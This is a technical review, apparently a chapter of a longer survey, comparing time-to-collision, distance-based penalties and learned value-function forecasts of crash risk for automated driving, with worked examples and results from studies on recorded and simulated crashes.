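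The method also leaves out how often leaders brake hard. At the American highway rate of once in 540 kilometres, a car travelling at 12 metres per second would brake hard about once in 12 hours, a chance of roughly 1 in 45,000 in any given second. The rate is higher in merging zones. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li and colleagues describe one near San Francisco Bay with over 70 times the average rate for California freeways, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 600. If a high reading without a crash is an exaggeration, this measure exaggerates too. It usefully shows how exposed the follower is, but it doesn't give the probability of a crash.

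### Where each error comes from

Time-to-collision (TTC) exaggerates danger most clearly when it is computed with the centre-distance shortcut, which gives short times for oncoming cars that will pass safely in opposite lanes. Eggert and Puphal found similar false alarms in their altered car-following scenes, where the score responded to cars that were going to pass each other at a distance. Liu and colleagues' complaint would make sense if they had seen a program that used the shortcut on two-way roads, but their paper does not say how they would have computed TTC.

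Other false alarms come from the choice of threshold. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 60 metres from a stationary queue, has a TTC of 4 seconds and needs to brake at only 1.9 metres per second squared. A system with a 5-second threshold would sound an alarm and one with a 1.5-second threshold would not, even though both measure TTC correctly. Westhofen and colleagues point out that interpreting TTC depends on what the car can do, and that a suitable threshold may differ between human and automated drivers. Turning TTC into a score also means choosing a formula, and 1/TTC is a poor choice for distant hazards.

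The remaining errors come from TTC itself, which is too low during a stop that is already under way and too high or infinite when the cars are close together but not yet closing fast. Modified TTC corrects the false alarm during the stop, but neither it nor a stricter threshold detects tailgating before anyone brakes, because an infinite TTC is above every threshold.

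## Forecasting either signal with a learned value function

Liu and colleagues accept that their penalty rises only at the last moment because, they argue, the car can predict it with "common value estimation methods". They are right in principle, since a value function turns a penalty at impact into a graded warning beforehand. How early the warning comes depends on the discount factor, the length of a time step and the crashes the system has learned from. But a value function cannot forecast danger that the signal leaves out. The distance-and-heading penalty stays at zero when the ego car hits the back of another car, so even a perfect forecast of the penalty is zero throughout the approach. The same methods can forecast TTC, but TTC also registers many encounters that end harmlessly.

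### Learning an estimate from the next estimate

The simplest way to learn a value function is Monte Carlo learning. After each drive, the software adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state and moves its estimate for that state towards the total. These totals are right on average but noisy, because each drive is only one of the many ways events could have gone.

Temporal-difference learning updates after every step instead. It compares the estimate for the state the car has just left with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

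$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and the step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The method learns partly from its own estimates, which reduces noise but lets errors in one estimate spread to others.

Suppose the same crash happens repeatedly, and the software divides the approach into half-second steps. The penalty is written without its minus sign, so a higher value means more danger. It is 1 at impact and 0 before. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, and all estimates start at zero.

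| Crashes so far | 2 s before impact | 1.5 s before | 1 s before | 0.5 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Very many | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Each crash moves the warning back one step, so with half-second steps it takes four crashes to reach the state two seconds before impact. With steps of 0.1 seconds it would take 20. Liu and colleagues list faster value learning as one benefit of letting each action last several steps. Other systems replay stored steps, so that one recorded crash can be used for many updates. Others combine the two methods by looking several steps ahead before relying on an estimate.

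### How far ahead a late penalty reaches

How much a discount factor reduces the value of a future crash depends on the step length. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps a second, a crash that is certain to happen in two seconds is 20 steps away, and its value is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. With two steps a second, the same crash is only four steps away, and its value is about 0.66.

| Time to a certain crash | Discount 0.9, steps of 0.1 s | Discount 0.9, steps of 0.5 s | Discount 0.99, steps of 0.1 s |
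|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2 s | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 3 s | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 5 s | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The Liu system took two steps a second, so its value function could in principle have reflected a head-on crash several seconds ahead. Most of that warning would have come from the episode ending early, which lost roughly 4.5 in future reward. Discounted to two seconds before the crash, that loss was about 3, compared with about 0.66 for the collision penalty. Ending the episode on contact, with no graded penalty, would therefore have produced most of the same warning.

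If the crash is certain, the value can be turned back into a time:

$$T = \Delta t \, \frac{\ln V}{\ln \gamma}$$

where Δ*t* is the step length. A value of 0.12 with a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds gives 2 seconds. The result is a kind of TTC, but it reflects what the cars actually do under the policy instead of assuming that they keep their present velocities. A car that is braking gently behind a queue can have a TTC of 1.4 seconds, but if the policy always completes the stop, the value is zero and the time is infinite. For a tailgater, TTC is infinite, but the value is above zero if cars in front sometimes braked hard during training and caused a crash.

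The conversion fails when the crash is uncertain, because the value depends on both how likely a crash is and how soon it would come. A value of 0.12 can mean a certain crash in two seconds, a 35% chance of a crash in one second, or a 12% chance of an immediate crash. These situations call for different responses. Even when a crash is certain, the conversion underestimates the average time to collision if the timing is uncertain. For a crash equally likely to come after one second or three, the formula gives 1.55 seconds, although the average is 2.

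Learning a second value with a different discount factor helps distinguish the two cases. With a factor of 0.99, the certain crash in two seconds has a value of 0.82, while the 12% chance of immediate impact stays at 0.12. Two values are enough to separate a crash's probability from its timing if it can happen at only one moment, but more are needed if it could happen at several different times.

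### Forecasting a signal other than the reward

The Liu network estimated one sum of all six reward terms, so a low value could mean an imminent crash, a red light or slow traffic. A general value function can forecast danger separately, because it is a value function for any signal the designer chooses, whether or not the system receives that signal as a reward. The designer also chooses the policy that the forecast assumes and a discount factor, which can vary between states and drop to zero where the forecast should stop. Temporal-difference learning trains the function as before, with the chosen signal in place of the reward.

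The signal can also be elapsed time. If it is 0.1 at every tenth of a second until contact, and the discount factor is 1, the value is the expected number of seconds until contact. *Perception as prediction using general value functions in autonomous driving applications* (Graves, Rezaee and Scheideman, 2020) describes earlier research in which robots learned quantities such as time-to-obstacle in this way.

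Graves and colleagues applied the idea to following another car. Their signal was 1 when a zone in front of the ego car was clear and 0 when something was in it. The zone's length was 4 metres plus the distance the car covers in three seconds, or about 87 metres at 100 km/h. They scaled the value to lie between 0 and 1 and trained versions with discount factors of 0.95, 0.975 and 0.983, which correspond to horizons of roughly one, two and three seconds. The policy kept the car's throttle and brake close to their current settings. This resembles the assumption behind TTC, but the value function learns the other car's likely behaviour from experience.

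Tests in a racing simulator required the ego car to stop behind a stationary vehicle from about 100 km/h, or to follow one at 80 km/h that stopped abruptly. Two simple controllers that used the forecasts drove much like an established cruise-control system with collision avoidance, as intended. One compared 21 possible actions at each step, while a conventional planner needed roughly 3,000 predictions for similar performance. A separate forecast for the car behind dropped when that car was braking too slowly and recovered once it braked harder. Forecasts trained in simulation also let a small real robot stop in time for obstacles and for a person stepping into its path.

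These tests show that a car can learn useful forecasts in traffic, but they do not measure crash prediction. The signal was following distance, and Graves and colleagues did not count false alarms or misses. They also found that the longest forecast was harder to learn, because large discount factors can make temporal-difference learning unstable.

A value function can forecast crashes themselves if the signal is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues used this signal without a discount in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (2018), and ended each simulated drive at the first crash or at a fixed time limit. Each drive could then contain at most one crash, so the expected sum of the signal is the probability of a crash before the limit. This probability does not indicate when the crash would happen.

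### Separating when from whether

*Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2024) recovers the timing with a system called CollisionPro, which learns 20 probabilities at once, for a crash within 0.1 seconds, within 0.2 seconds and so on up to 2 seconds. These probabilities distinguish a certain crash in two seconds, where only the last is high, from a 12% chance of immediate impact, where all 20 are about 12%.

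The intermediate probabilities also make temporal-difference learning possible without a discount. A two-second estimate made one step later would look 2.1 seconds ahead of the present, which is too far. The system instead uses the estimate for the remaining 1.9 seconds:

$$P(\text{crash within 2 s}) = P(\text{crash in the next 0.1 s}) + P(\text{no crash yet, then one within 1.9 s})$$

The system can therefore train each probability estimate on the estimate for the next shorter time window, and it trains the estimate for the shortest window directly on whether the car crashed. It also penalizes estimates outside the range from 0 to 1 and estimates that fall as the time window grows.

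Steinecker and colleagues trained it on 2,000 drives in CARLA with 30 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Other drivers often sped, ran red lights or followed too closely, and the ego car drove 25% over the speed limit, so 744 of the drives ended in a collision. The table gives the share of 50 new collisions in which the two-second probability exceeded a threshold.

| Time before the collision | Threshold 1.25% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
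|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| 1.6–2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 38% |

A threshold of 1.25% therefore detected most crashes well over a second ahead, but Steinecker and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. As they argue, a single forecast of 10% is not wrong merely because no crash follows, but crashes should follow about 10% of all such forecasts, and the designer of a warning system needs to know how often it would go off. No drive lasted more than 3,000 steps, so the two seconds before a crash made up at least 0.25% of all steps. The 1.25% threshold is at most five times this average risk, which may be low enough to cause many false alarms.

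### Adding up time-to-collision

A value function for TTC can use the straight-line score with a three-second threshold. Suppose the ego car is closing in on a stationary obstacle with a TTC of 2 seconds, the steps are half a second long and the discount factor is 0.9. If the car crashes, the scores are 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, and their discounted sum is

$$0.33 + 0.9(0.50) + 0.81(0.67) + 0.73(0.83) + 0.66(1) = 2.59$$

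If the car instead swerves clear just after TTC reaches 1 second, only the first three terms remain, and they sum to 1.32. That is half the value for the crash, whereas a penalty at impact gives the near miss a value of zero.

A value of 1.32 is reasonable as a measure of how close the encounter came to a crash, but it is far too high as a forecast of crashes, especially since most dangerous approaches end in evasion. The value function learns the average outcome, so if one such approach in a hundred ends in a crash, the value is about 1.34, nearly the same as if none did. With the penalty at impact instead, the value is 0.0066, compared with 0.66 for a certain crash.

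Adding up scores also penalizes long encounters more than short ones. In the gentle stop behind a queue, TTC never falls below 1.4 seconds but stays low for about three seconds. The discounted sum, again starting from a TTC of 2 seconds, is therefore 2.13. By this measure, the routine stop is much worse than the last-second swerve and nearly as bad as the crash.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the value track the worst future moment instead of a sum. The approach comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that studies which states a system can be steered into or kept out of. Applied to the same TTC scores, it gives a more sensible order.

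| What happens after a TTC of 2 s | Penalty at impact, discounted sum | TTC score, discounted sum | TTC score, worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.66 | 2.59 | 1 |
| Swerve after TTC reaches 1 s | 0 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Gentle stop | 0 | 2.13 | 0.53 |

Jiang and colleagues do not use TTC. Their signal, *h*, combines how close the outlines of the car and an obstacle are to overlapping with how close the car is to spinning out of control. It is negative when the car is safe and positive when it is not. The learning target is

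$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\}$$

so a danger that lies ahead raises the value now, but moments milder than the worst one hardly add to it. The discount makes the learning converge and slightly lowers distant peaks. With a factor of 0.9, this target would give the crash in the TTC example a value of 0.85 two seconds ahead, and the near miss 0.62.

The value also assumes the best available driving rather than the driver's usual habits. If it is positive, the car cannot stay safe even with the best actions, so this value comes closest to measuring danger as how hard a crash is to avoid. Jiang and colleagues learned it from recordings of a real car driven at its limits, then used it as a safety cost to train a policy that steers around an obstacle on a slippery road. They report that the policy reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods they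 compared it with.

Forecasting TTC is not necessarily easy either. Wulfe and colleagues had no crashes in their real traffic data, recorded on a highway in Los Angeles, so they predicted whether a vehicle's TTC would fall below 3 seconds, which happened in about 5% of the samples. They scored the predictions by average precision, which combines precision across all thresholds and would be about 0.05 for random guesses. All their models scored clearly higher than that, but they still judged that the models performed "quite poorly".

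### Too few crashes to learn from

A value function trained on a penalty at impact learns from crash-free drives only that no crash followed. Wulfe and colleagues addressed this by building a statistical model of highway scenes and adjusting it step by step to produce more crashes 10 to 20 seconds later. Unexpectedly, the adjusted model made the ego driver attentive at first and slower than the car in front. This prevented an early crash, so the driver could later speed up, become distracted and hit that car within the required window.

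In a fully simulated test, adding these scenes improved predictions for risky situations. On the real highway data, simulated scenes from a simpler generator helped when real low-TTC examples were scarce. With enough real examples, the model trained only on real data did best, because the simulated drivers did not behave quite like real ones.

Steinecker and colleagues instead sampled moments near crashes ten times as often as others during training. They gave each one a tenth of the weight so that the oversampling would not inflate the probabilities. This makes better use of recorded crashes but does not add new kinds of crashes. They also warn that training in unusually dangerous traffic may make the system overestimate risk elsewhere.

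The feedback that *ScenePilot* adds at every step comes from distance. Its risk predictor is a value function for a signal of 1 at a collision, trained to forecast failures of the ego car while other vehicles try to provoke them. The learning target includes the extra term

$$\gamma F(s') - F(s), \quad F(s) = \frac{\kappa}{d(s)}$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest adversarial vehicle and κ is a constant. With κ at 1 metre and a discount factor of 0.9, a car that comes 10 metres closer in one step, from 20 metres to 10, adds 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.04. Over a whole drive, each *F* is added at one step and subtracted at the next, which leaves only −*F* for the starting state. Adding *F* back to the finished estimate should therefore recover the original collision value.

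This recovery is imperfect in the design *ScenePilot* describes. For a car that is close but harmless, the correct network output would be −*F*, but the output must lie between 0 and 1, so the closest it can output is 0. Once the software adds *F* back, the risk cannot fall below κ/*d*, and a car driving safely alongside looks dangerous just because it is near. The isotropic distance factor has the same fault. How much it matters depends on κ.

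Scenarios generated with only a physical feasibility constraint caused collisions in 75% of runs at red lights and 74% in right turns. Adding the risk predictor raised these rates to 93% and 91%. This supports the predictor as a whole, but the comparison did not vary the distance term, so it doesn't show whether that term contributed.

### A separate risk estimate

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, give another reason not to rely on an ordinary value function for collisions. Their driving system predicts the next 1.6 seconds for 135 candidate manoeuvres at a time and scores each by its predicted rewards and final value. A collision affects this score mainly through the reward at one step, which is reduced by discounting and which the network may predict badly because collisions are rare. Qu and colleagues therefore added a separate risk head to the network, which estimates the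 probability that a collision has happened by each of the 16 predicted steps.

The system was trained on 22 million steps of simulated driving with about 30,600 collisions. Many of the collisions came from partly trained drivers, and others from deliberate mistakes such as braking late. In recorded driving, hard braking often accompanies danger, so a network could learn that braking causes crashes. To prevent this, training penalized the risk head whenever its predicted risk rose after braking was added to a copy of a manoeuvre.

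The planner already had a value function and a reward that penalized collisions, so adding the risk head tests whether those were enough on their own. Across 228 drives with each version, the risk head cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres and collisions with vehicles from 31.7 to 28.3. The share of routes completed without a collision rose from 38% to 50%. At least in this system, the value function had therefore left out useful information about danger.

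The risk head's outputs are not ordinary probabilities, however, because training weighted steps by which a collision had happened 20 times as much as other steps, and nothing later corrected for this. If the head fitted the weighted data perfectly, it would output about 51% for a true probability of 5%, so a 50% threshold is less strict than it sounds.

Qu and colleagues tested the head on 450 recorded collisions and 150 stretches of driving without one. From one second before impact, it gave at least 95% of the collisions a reading above 50%, and it never gave a reading that high in the collision-free stretches. Its timing was less accurate. Between 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact, it predicted only 54% to 57% of collisions by the step at which they happened, and it usually placed the others too late. The test was also easier than real driving, because the collisions came from the training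 data and the head received the actions the driver was about to take.

### Whose driving the forecast describes

A learned value is a forecast under a particular policy, so it can be accurate for one driver and wrong for another in the same situation. Wulfe and colleagues simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories 100 times each and found that drivers' traits, such as aggressiveness, helped more in predicting rear-end crashes as the forecast reached further ahead. They gave their network these traits as inputs so that one value function covered many kinds of driver. In real traffic, a system has to infer the traits from how each car moves.

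Warnings make the problem worse because they change how people drive. Steinecker and colleagues note that a driver who responds to a warning departs from the policy the estimate was based on. The warning may still have been right, but if the system later learns from the new drives, in which such situations rarely end in crashes, it may lower its estimates. A warning system should therefore keep estimating what would happen if the driver didn't respond, which requires examples of drivers who didn't respond.

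Estimating the value of each action avoids part of this problem, because the system can then compare braking with carrying on. But it can also lead the system to choose an action whose danger it has underestimated. Qu and colleagues prove that if a planner picks the candidate with the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if the errors for every candidate average zero. The largest errors are likely to be for manoeuvres that are rare in the training data.

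This may be why the risk head did so much worse on the system's own crashes. In its 228 test drives, the final system collided 68 times while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the risk reading for its chosen plan exceeded 50% in only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. The typical reading stayed below 2% until impact. The planner had already rejected most plans with high readings, so the remaining crashes came largely from plans with low ones. Readings were still somewhat higher before crashes than in harmless driving.

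Jiang and colleagues guard against this kind of optimism while learning the value. Searching all possible actions for the safest would favour actions that never appear in the recordings, where the network's estimates can be far too low. Their method instead leans towards the safer actions that drivers actually took, so it may overlook a safe manoeuvre nobody tried. The theory assumes the worst possible disturbance, such as a sudden loss of grip, at every step. But the learning target uses only the next state in the recording, so the value covers only the disturbances that the data include.

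More driving can extend the range of situations the estimates cover, but mainly in the places where that driving happens. Qu and colleagues let their system drive for another 28 hours in the four towns of its training data and updated its predictions, including those of the risk head. Its CARLA driving score rose by 0.07 on its training routes in those towns but did not change in two towns where it had never trained.

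## How the measures do against recorded crashes

TTC detects most recorded near-crashes in which one car closes in on another in the same lane, but it misses many in which vehicles cross, merge or change lanes. There are fewer results for distance, and they are worse. Evidence on the distance-and-heading penalty is only indirect.

### How the tests are built

Testing a measure requires recordings of dangerous events, recordings of ordinary driving, and a rule for counting alarms. The largest source of recordings is SHRP2, an American study that put recording equipment in more than 3,300 participants' cars between 2010 and 2013. Its analysts labelled 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes, meaning situations that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre. *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* (Jiao, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology,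 tested several measures on 2,591 of these events.

*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* took its near-crashes from the 100-Car study, which is also American but older and smaller. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used both datasets. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate database of reconstructed crashes.

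Crashes are easier to obtain in simulation. *iPrism* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2024) used 4,810 dangerous scenarios run in the CARLA simulator. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used 5,050 short simulated highway drives and one real crash.

| Study | Dangerous events | Harmless comparison | Do the authors test their own measure? |
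|---|---|---|---|
| *A Unified Probabilistic Approach* | 66 real near-crashes | First 3 seconds of the same recordings | Yes |
| Jiao | 110 real crashes, 2,481 real near-crashes | Other road users nearby, before the danger began | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 180 real crashes and near-crashes, plus SHRP2 crashes | 129 safe stretches in the 100-Car test | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | 658 real crashes | 44,180 real encounters without a crash | Yes |
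| Yan and colleagues | 50 simulated crashes, 1 real crash | 5,000 simulated drives | No, but their funder had proposed one of the measures |
| Cui and colleagues | 1,577 simulated crashes | None for lead times | Yes |

The choice of events can favour some measures. The SHRP2 data do not identify which road user was the dangerous one, so Jiao chose one by a vote among the measures. Jiao kept an event only if one candidate received more than a third of the votes and fewer than a third went against it. This rule and earlier filters cut the test from 4,875 events to 2,591. At least eight of the measures used in the vote were versions of Jiao's own, and four were older ones. The measures largely agreed on the remaining events, so these are probably easier than average. The cars also had only forward radar, so the test leaves out cars struck from behind.

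Lead times from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies count them differently. Suppose a reading crosses the alarm threshold five seconds before impact, returns to the safe side two seconds later, and crosses again one second before impact. Li and colleagues count from the first alarm, which gives five seconds. Jiao counts from the last crossing, which gives one second. Cheng and colleagues would also give one second, but only if the alarm stayed on until the last recorded frame.

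### Distance and TTC on the same events

*A Unified Probabilistic Approach* makes the most direct comparison on real events. Its distance measure is the gap divided by the follower's stopping distance when braking at 5.5 metres per second squared, which accounts for the follower's speed but not the closing speed. An alarm in the three seconds before the vehicles were closest counted as a detection, and an alarm in the first three seconds of the recording counted as false. The table shows each measure at the threshold that best balanced detections against false alarms.

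| Measure | Alarm threshold | Near-crashes detected, of 66 | Recordings with a false alarm, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ÷ stopping distance | 0.52 | 38 | 17 |
| TTC | 4.2 s | 62 | 0 |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.45 m/s² | 61 | 5 |
| The paper's own measure | Intensity 17 | 63 | 3 |

The distance measure did much worse than TTC on both counts. At 30 metres per second, its threshold is a gap of 43 metres, about the average following distance in the highway recordings discussed earlier, so it would trigger warnings in much ordinary driving. At 10 metres per second, it would trigger no warning until the gap fell below 4.7 metres, however fast the car was closing in.

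The test suited TTC because 64 of the 66 near-crashes involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same events they scored it on, so all the results look somewhat better than they would on new events. TTC's best threshold was far longer than the 1.5 seconds many studies use.

The simulated comparison in *iPrism* seems to favour distance. Cui and colleagues compared TTC and the distance to the closest vehicle in the ego car's path with their own Safety-Threat Indicator (STI), the share of the ego car's possible future paths that other vehicles block. The STI is 0 if they block none and 1 if no escape route remains. They also tested a measure from planning software that reflects how much each vehicle affects the ego car's plans. The table gives average lead times in seconds.

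| Measure | Cut-in from behind | Cut-in from ahead | Car ahead slows | Hit from behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.30 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Distance to closest vehicle in path | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.50 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Planner measure, trained on all scenarios | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Planner measure, trained without cut-ins | 0.14 | 3.36 | 1.23 | 0.01 | 1.19 |
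| STI | 2.94 | 8.37 | 2.22 | 1.23 | 3.69 |

Distance gave 2.2 seconds more warning than TTC when the car ahead slowed. The test counted as a warning any unbroken run of readings above zero risk that lasted until the crash, with no limit on false alarms, so an alarm that never switched off would have scored best. The lead times for distance and TTC also had the same standard deviation, 0.89 seconds, which suggests that the distance measure switched on a fixed time earlier, perhaps as soon as a car appeared ahead. TTC fell in much the same way whether or not the car ahead was about to be hit, and Cui and colleagues report similar trends for distance.

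The same counting rule inflates the STI's average lead time of 3.69 seconds. Even in Argoverse, a collection of ordinary recorded drives, the combined STI for all nearby vehicles was above zero about half the time. The STI in the lead-time test also used the other vehicles' true future paths, which no car on the road would have. The averages give each scenario type equal weight, although the ego car crashed 770 times in one type and 118 times in another. Weighted by the number of crashes, the average lead times are about 2.6 seconds for the STI, 0.4 for distance and 0.3 for TTC.

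Counting prevented crashes avoids the problem of an alarm that is always on. Automatic braking triggered by TTC prevented 108 of the 118 crashes in which the car ahead slowed, but none of the 689 cut-in crashes. A controller that Cui and colleagues trained with the STI in its reward prevented 103 of the slowing crashes and 419 of the cut-in crashes. Trained without the STI, it prevented 102 and 6. When they also allowed the controller to accelerate, it avoided 282 of the 770 crashes from behind. They did not test braking triggered by distance.

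### What these results say about the penalty

None of these six studies tests the distance-and-heading penalty, but some of their conclusions still apply to it. With one other car nearby, setting an alarm on the distance factor is equivalent to setting one on distance, because the factor always falls as distance grows. For example, with *d*₀ at 5 metres and a length scale of one metre, a threshold of 0.05 on the factor is a threshold of 8 metres. A different length scale changes the equivalent distance but not which encounter ranks as more dangerous. If distance alone separates crashes from ordinary driving poorly, so does the distance factor, whatever its settings. Only summing the factor over several cars can change the ranking.

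The stopping-distance measure adjusts for the follower's speed, so its result is not quite a test of plain distance. Plain distance would probably do worse wherever speeds vary. The distance measure in *iPrism* also differs from the distance factor, because it excludes vehicles outside the ego car's path.

The direction factor does change the ranking, and in these datasets it would make it worse. Of the 2,591 events in Jiao's test, 1,787 were rear-end conflicts with a vehicle ahead. The penalty is zero when the car ahead faces away, so no threshold could separate those events from an empty road. The penalty could detect at most 31% of the events, and probably far fewer, because most of the others involved a vehicle in the next lane, where the penalty also tends to be zero if its band is narrow.

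These tests provide almost no evidence about the head-on encounters for which Liu and colleagues designed the penalty. Only one of the 180 events reconstructed from the 100-Car data involved oncoming traffic, and it was not among the 66 in the comparison. *iPrism* has no head-on scenario.

Distance does much better when the measure takes account of what is normal for the situation. Jiao's generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) learns from ordinary driving how much space road users usually leave, given their speeds, directions and sizes. It then scores how unusual the present spacing is:

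$$\text{GSSM} = \log_{10}\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - F)}\right]$$

where *F* is the share of comparable encounters with a smaller spacing. The score is 0 for a typical spacing and 2.84 if only one spacing in a thousand is smaller. In one analysis, Jiao set the alarm at 2.52, which corresponds to roughly the closest 0.2% of spacings.

GSSM scored 0.90 and two-dimensional TTC scored 0.82 on the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect measure scores 1. Like the penalty, GSSM is a distance measure with a heading component, but it also includes relative speed. The result supports using distance together with speed and direction, but not using distance without speed.

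### Crashes that TTC misses

To find the latest moment at which an alarm could still have helped, Yan and colleagues computed, for each instant before a crash, whether the ego car could have avoided it by any combination of braking and steering, given the paths the other vehicles actually took. A good measure should trigger an alarm before the crash becomes unavoidable. They counted every alarm in a drive without a crash as false, even during a near miss.

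One study compared one-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) with two more elaborate measures. The PEGASUS criticality metric finds how hard the ego car would have to brake or steer if the other vehicles kept their present velocities. The model predictive instantaneous safety metric (MPrISM) assumes that one other vehicle acts as dangerously as it can while the ego car responds as well as it can. TTC was the worst of the three at distinguishing dangerous moments from safe ones across all thresholds. The PEGASUS metric usually detected more of the dangerous moments than TTC at similar precision, and MPrISM detected the most but generally had lower precision.

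TTC missed one crash in which another car cut in, because that car was not yet in the ego car's lane. It missed another, in which both cars moved into the same lane at once, for the same reason and because the car in front was faster. One-dimensional TTC also cannot detect a car approaching from behind. In the one real crash, at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a car entered without yielding. TTC gave no alarm, while the PEGASUS metric gave one 0.5 seconds and MPrISM 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable.

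MPrISM treats cars as discs, as the distance factor does, and this led to both false alarms and missed crashes. It counted a collision whenever the centres of two cars came within 4 metres. The simulated cars were 5 metres long and the lanes 4 metres wide, so two cars driving side by side in adjacent lanes were already at the threshold, but two cars could touch nose to tail without counting as a collision. MPrISM gave a false alarm when the ego car safely overtook another car, and it missed the crash in which both cars moved into the same lane. Using a smaller disc reduced the false alarms but caused MPrISM to miss more crashes.

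Two-dimensional TTC removes some but not all of these blind spots. Jiao compared it with GSSM and with anticipated collision time, which is the shortest distance between two road users divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. The table gives the highest precision each measure achieved while detecting at least 80% of the events.

| Type of event | Number | Two-dimensional TTC | Anticipated collision time | GSSM |
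|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 93% | 88% | 95% |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 611 | 63% | 68% | 70% |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | Never detected 80% | 79% | 76% |
| Merging | 29 | Never detected 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | Never detected 80% | 76% | 80% |

In the last three rows, two-dimensional TTC detected fewer than four in five events, even at the most generous threshold. This is probably because it is infinite whenever the predicted paths miss each other, even narrowly. Each row has few events, but the failure occurs in all three.

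Anticipated collision time is closely related to the centre-distance shortcut, so it stays finite in many of these encounters. That property makes the shortcut exaggerate the danger of oncoming traffic, but it helped anticipated collision time here. Over all events, when each measure had to detect at least 90%, anticipated collision time reached a precision of 80% and two-dimensional TTC reached 67%. The gap might narrow or reverse on roads with more oncoming traffic.

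Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in two-dimensional TTC, which worked very well for most of the dangerous sequences in the 100-Car data but was nearly useless for the rest. It detected 80% of the dangerous sequences with 99% precision, but precision fell to 65% when it had to detect 90%. An alarm that was always on would have had 58% precision, because 180 of the 309 sequences were dangerous.

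TTC did much worse on the SHRP2 crashes. The paper lists its precision at 80% recall as zero, presumably because no threshold detected 80% of the crashes. GSSM and the score that Li and colleagues developed both reached 96%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline of the older measures to the change of dataset, but TTC is not trained on data, so the cause must lie in the encounters or the recordings. The 100-Car events were mostly near-crashes, while the SHRP2 events were all crashes.

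Measurement error may also have contributed. SHRP2 does not release the cars' positions, so Jiao reconstructed their paths from speed and turning rate, and the paths of other road users from forward radar. Small errors in these paths would affect TTC much more than a measure of spacing.

### Close calls that end well

Cheng and colleagues criticize TTC for the opposite error, overstating danger. They argue that a single time cannot show how hard a crash is to avoid, because road users can move in any direction to avoid it. In one of their examples, a car braked during a merge to let another go first. TTC kept falling as the cars drew closer, although the braking had already resolved most of the conflict. Two-dimensional TTC reached its minimum of 1.64 seconds when almost no further action was needed, then jumped to infinity.

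Their alternative, evasive acceleration, is the smallest constant change in the two vehicles' relative motion that would prevent a collision:

$$\text{EA} = \min \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{r}(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}s^2 \ \text{avoids contact for every } s \text{ from 0 to } T$$

Here **r**(*s*) is the predicted relative position *s* seconds from now, **a** is the added relative acceleration, and *T* is how many seconds ahead the calculation covers. Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on another car 40 metres ahead, and both are 2 metres wide. Braking alone would require 1.25 metres per second squared. Moving 2 metres sideways in the four seconds before contact requires only 0.25, so evasive acceleration is about 0.25. The calculation does not account for kerbs or for whether the next lane is free.

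In the merging encounter, evasive acceleration peaked at 1.21 metres per second squared and had fallen to 0.07 by the moment of lowest TTC. In a real side-on crash in Hunan, China, it was 1.25 metres per second squared at 1.7 seconds before impact and rose to 32 just before impact, which is more than any car can achieve by braking or swerving.

Cheng and colleagues tested the measure by comparing readings from the last 1.5 seconds before each crash with the single most dangerous reading from each harmless encounter. At thresholds that falsely flagged 1% of the harmless encounters, evasive acceleration flagged 76% of the pre-crash readings, while two-dimensional TTC flagged 48%. This is better evidence than the merging example that TTC reacts too strongly to close calls, and gives some support to Liu and colleagues' complaint that TTC exaggerates danger. It does not support their distance-based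 remedy, because many harmless close calls, such as passing near a pedestrian, also involve short distances. Cheng and colleagues name the distance between the vehicles' outlines as a baseline for some analyses, but their main tables give no score for it.

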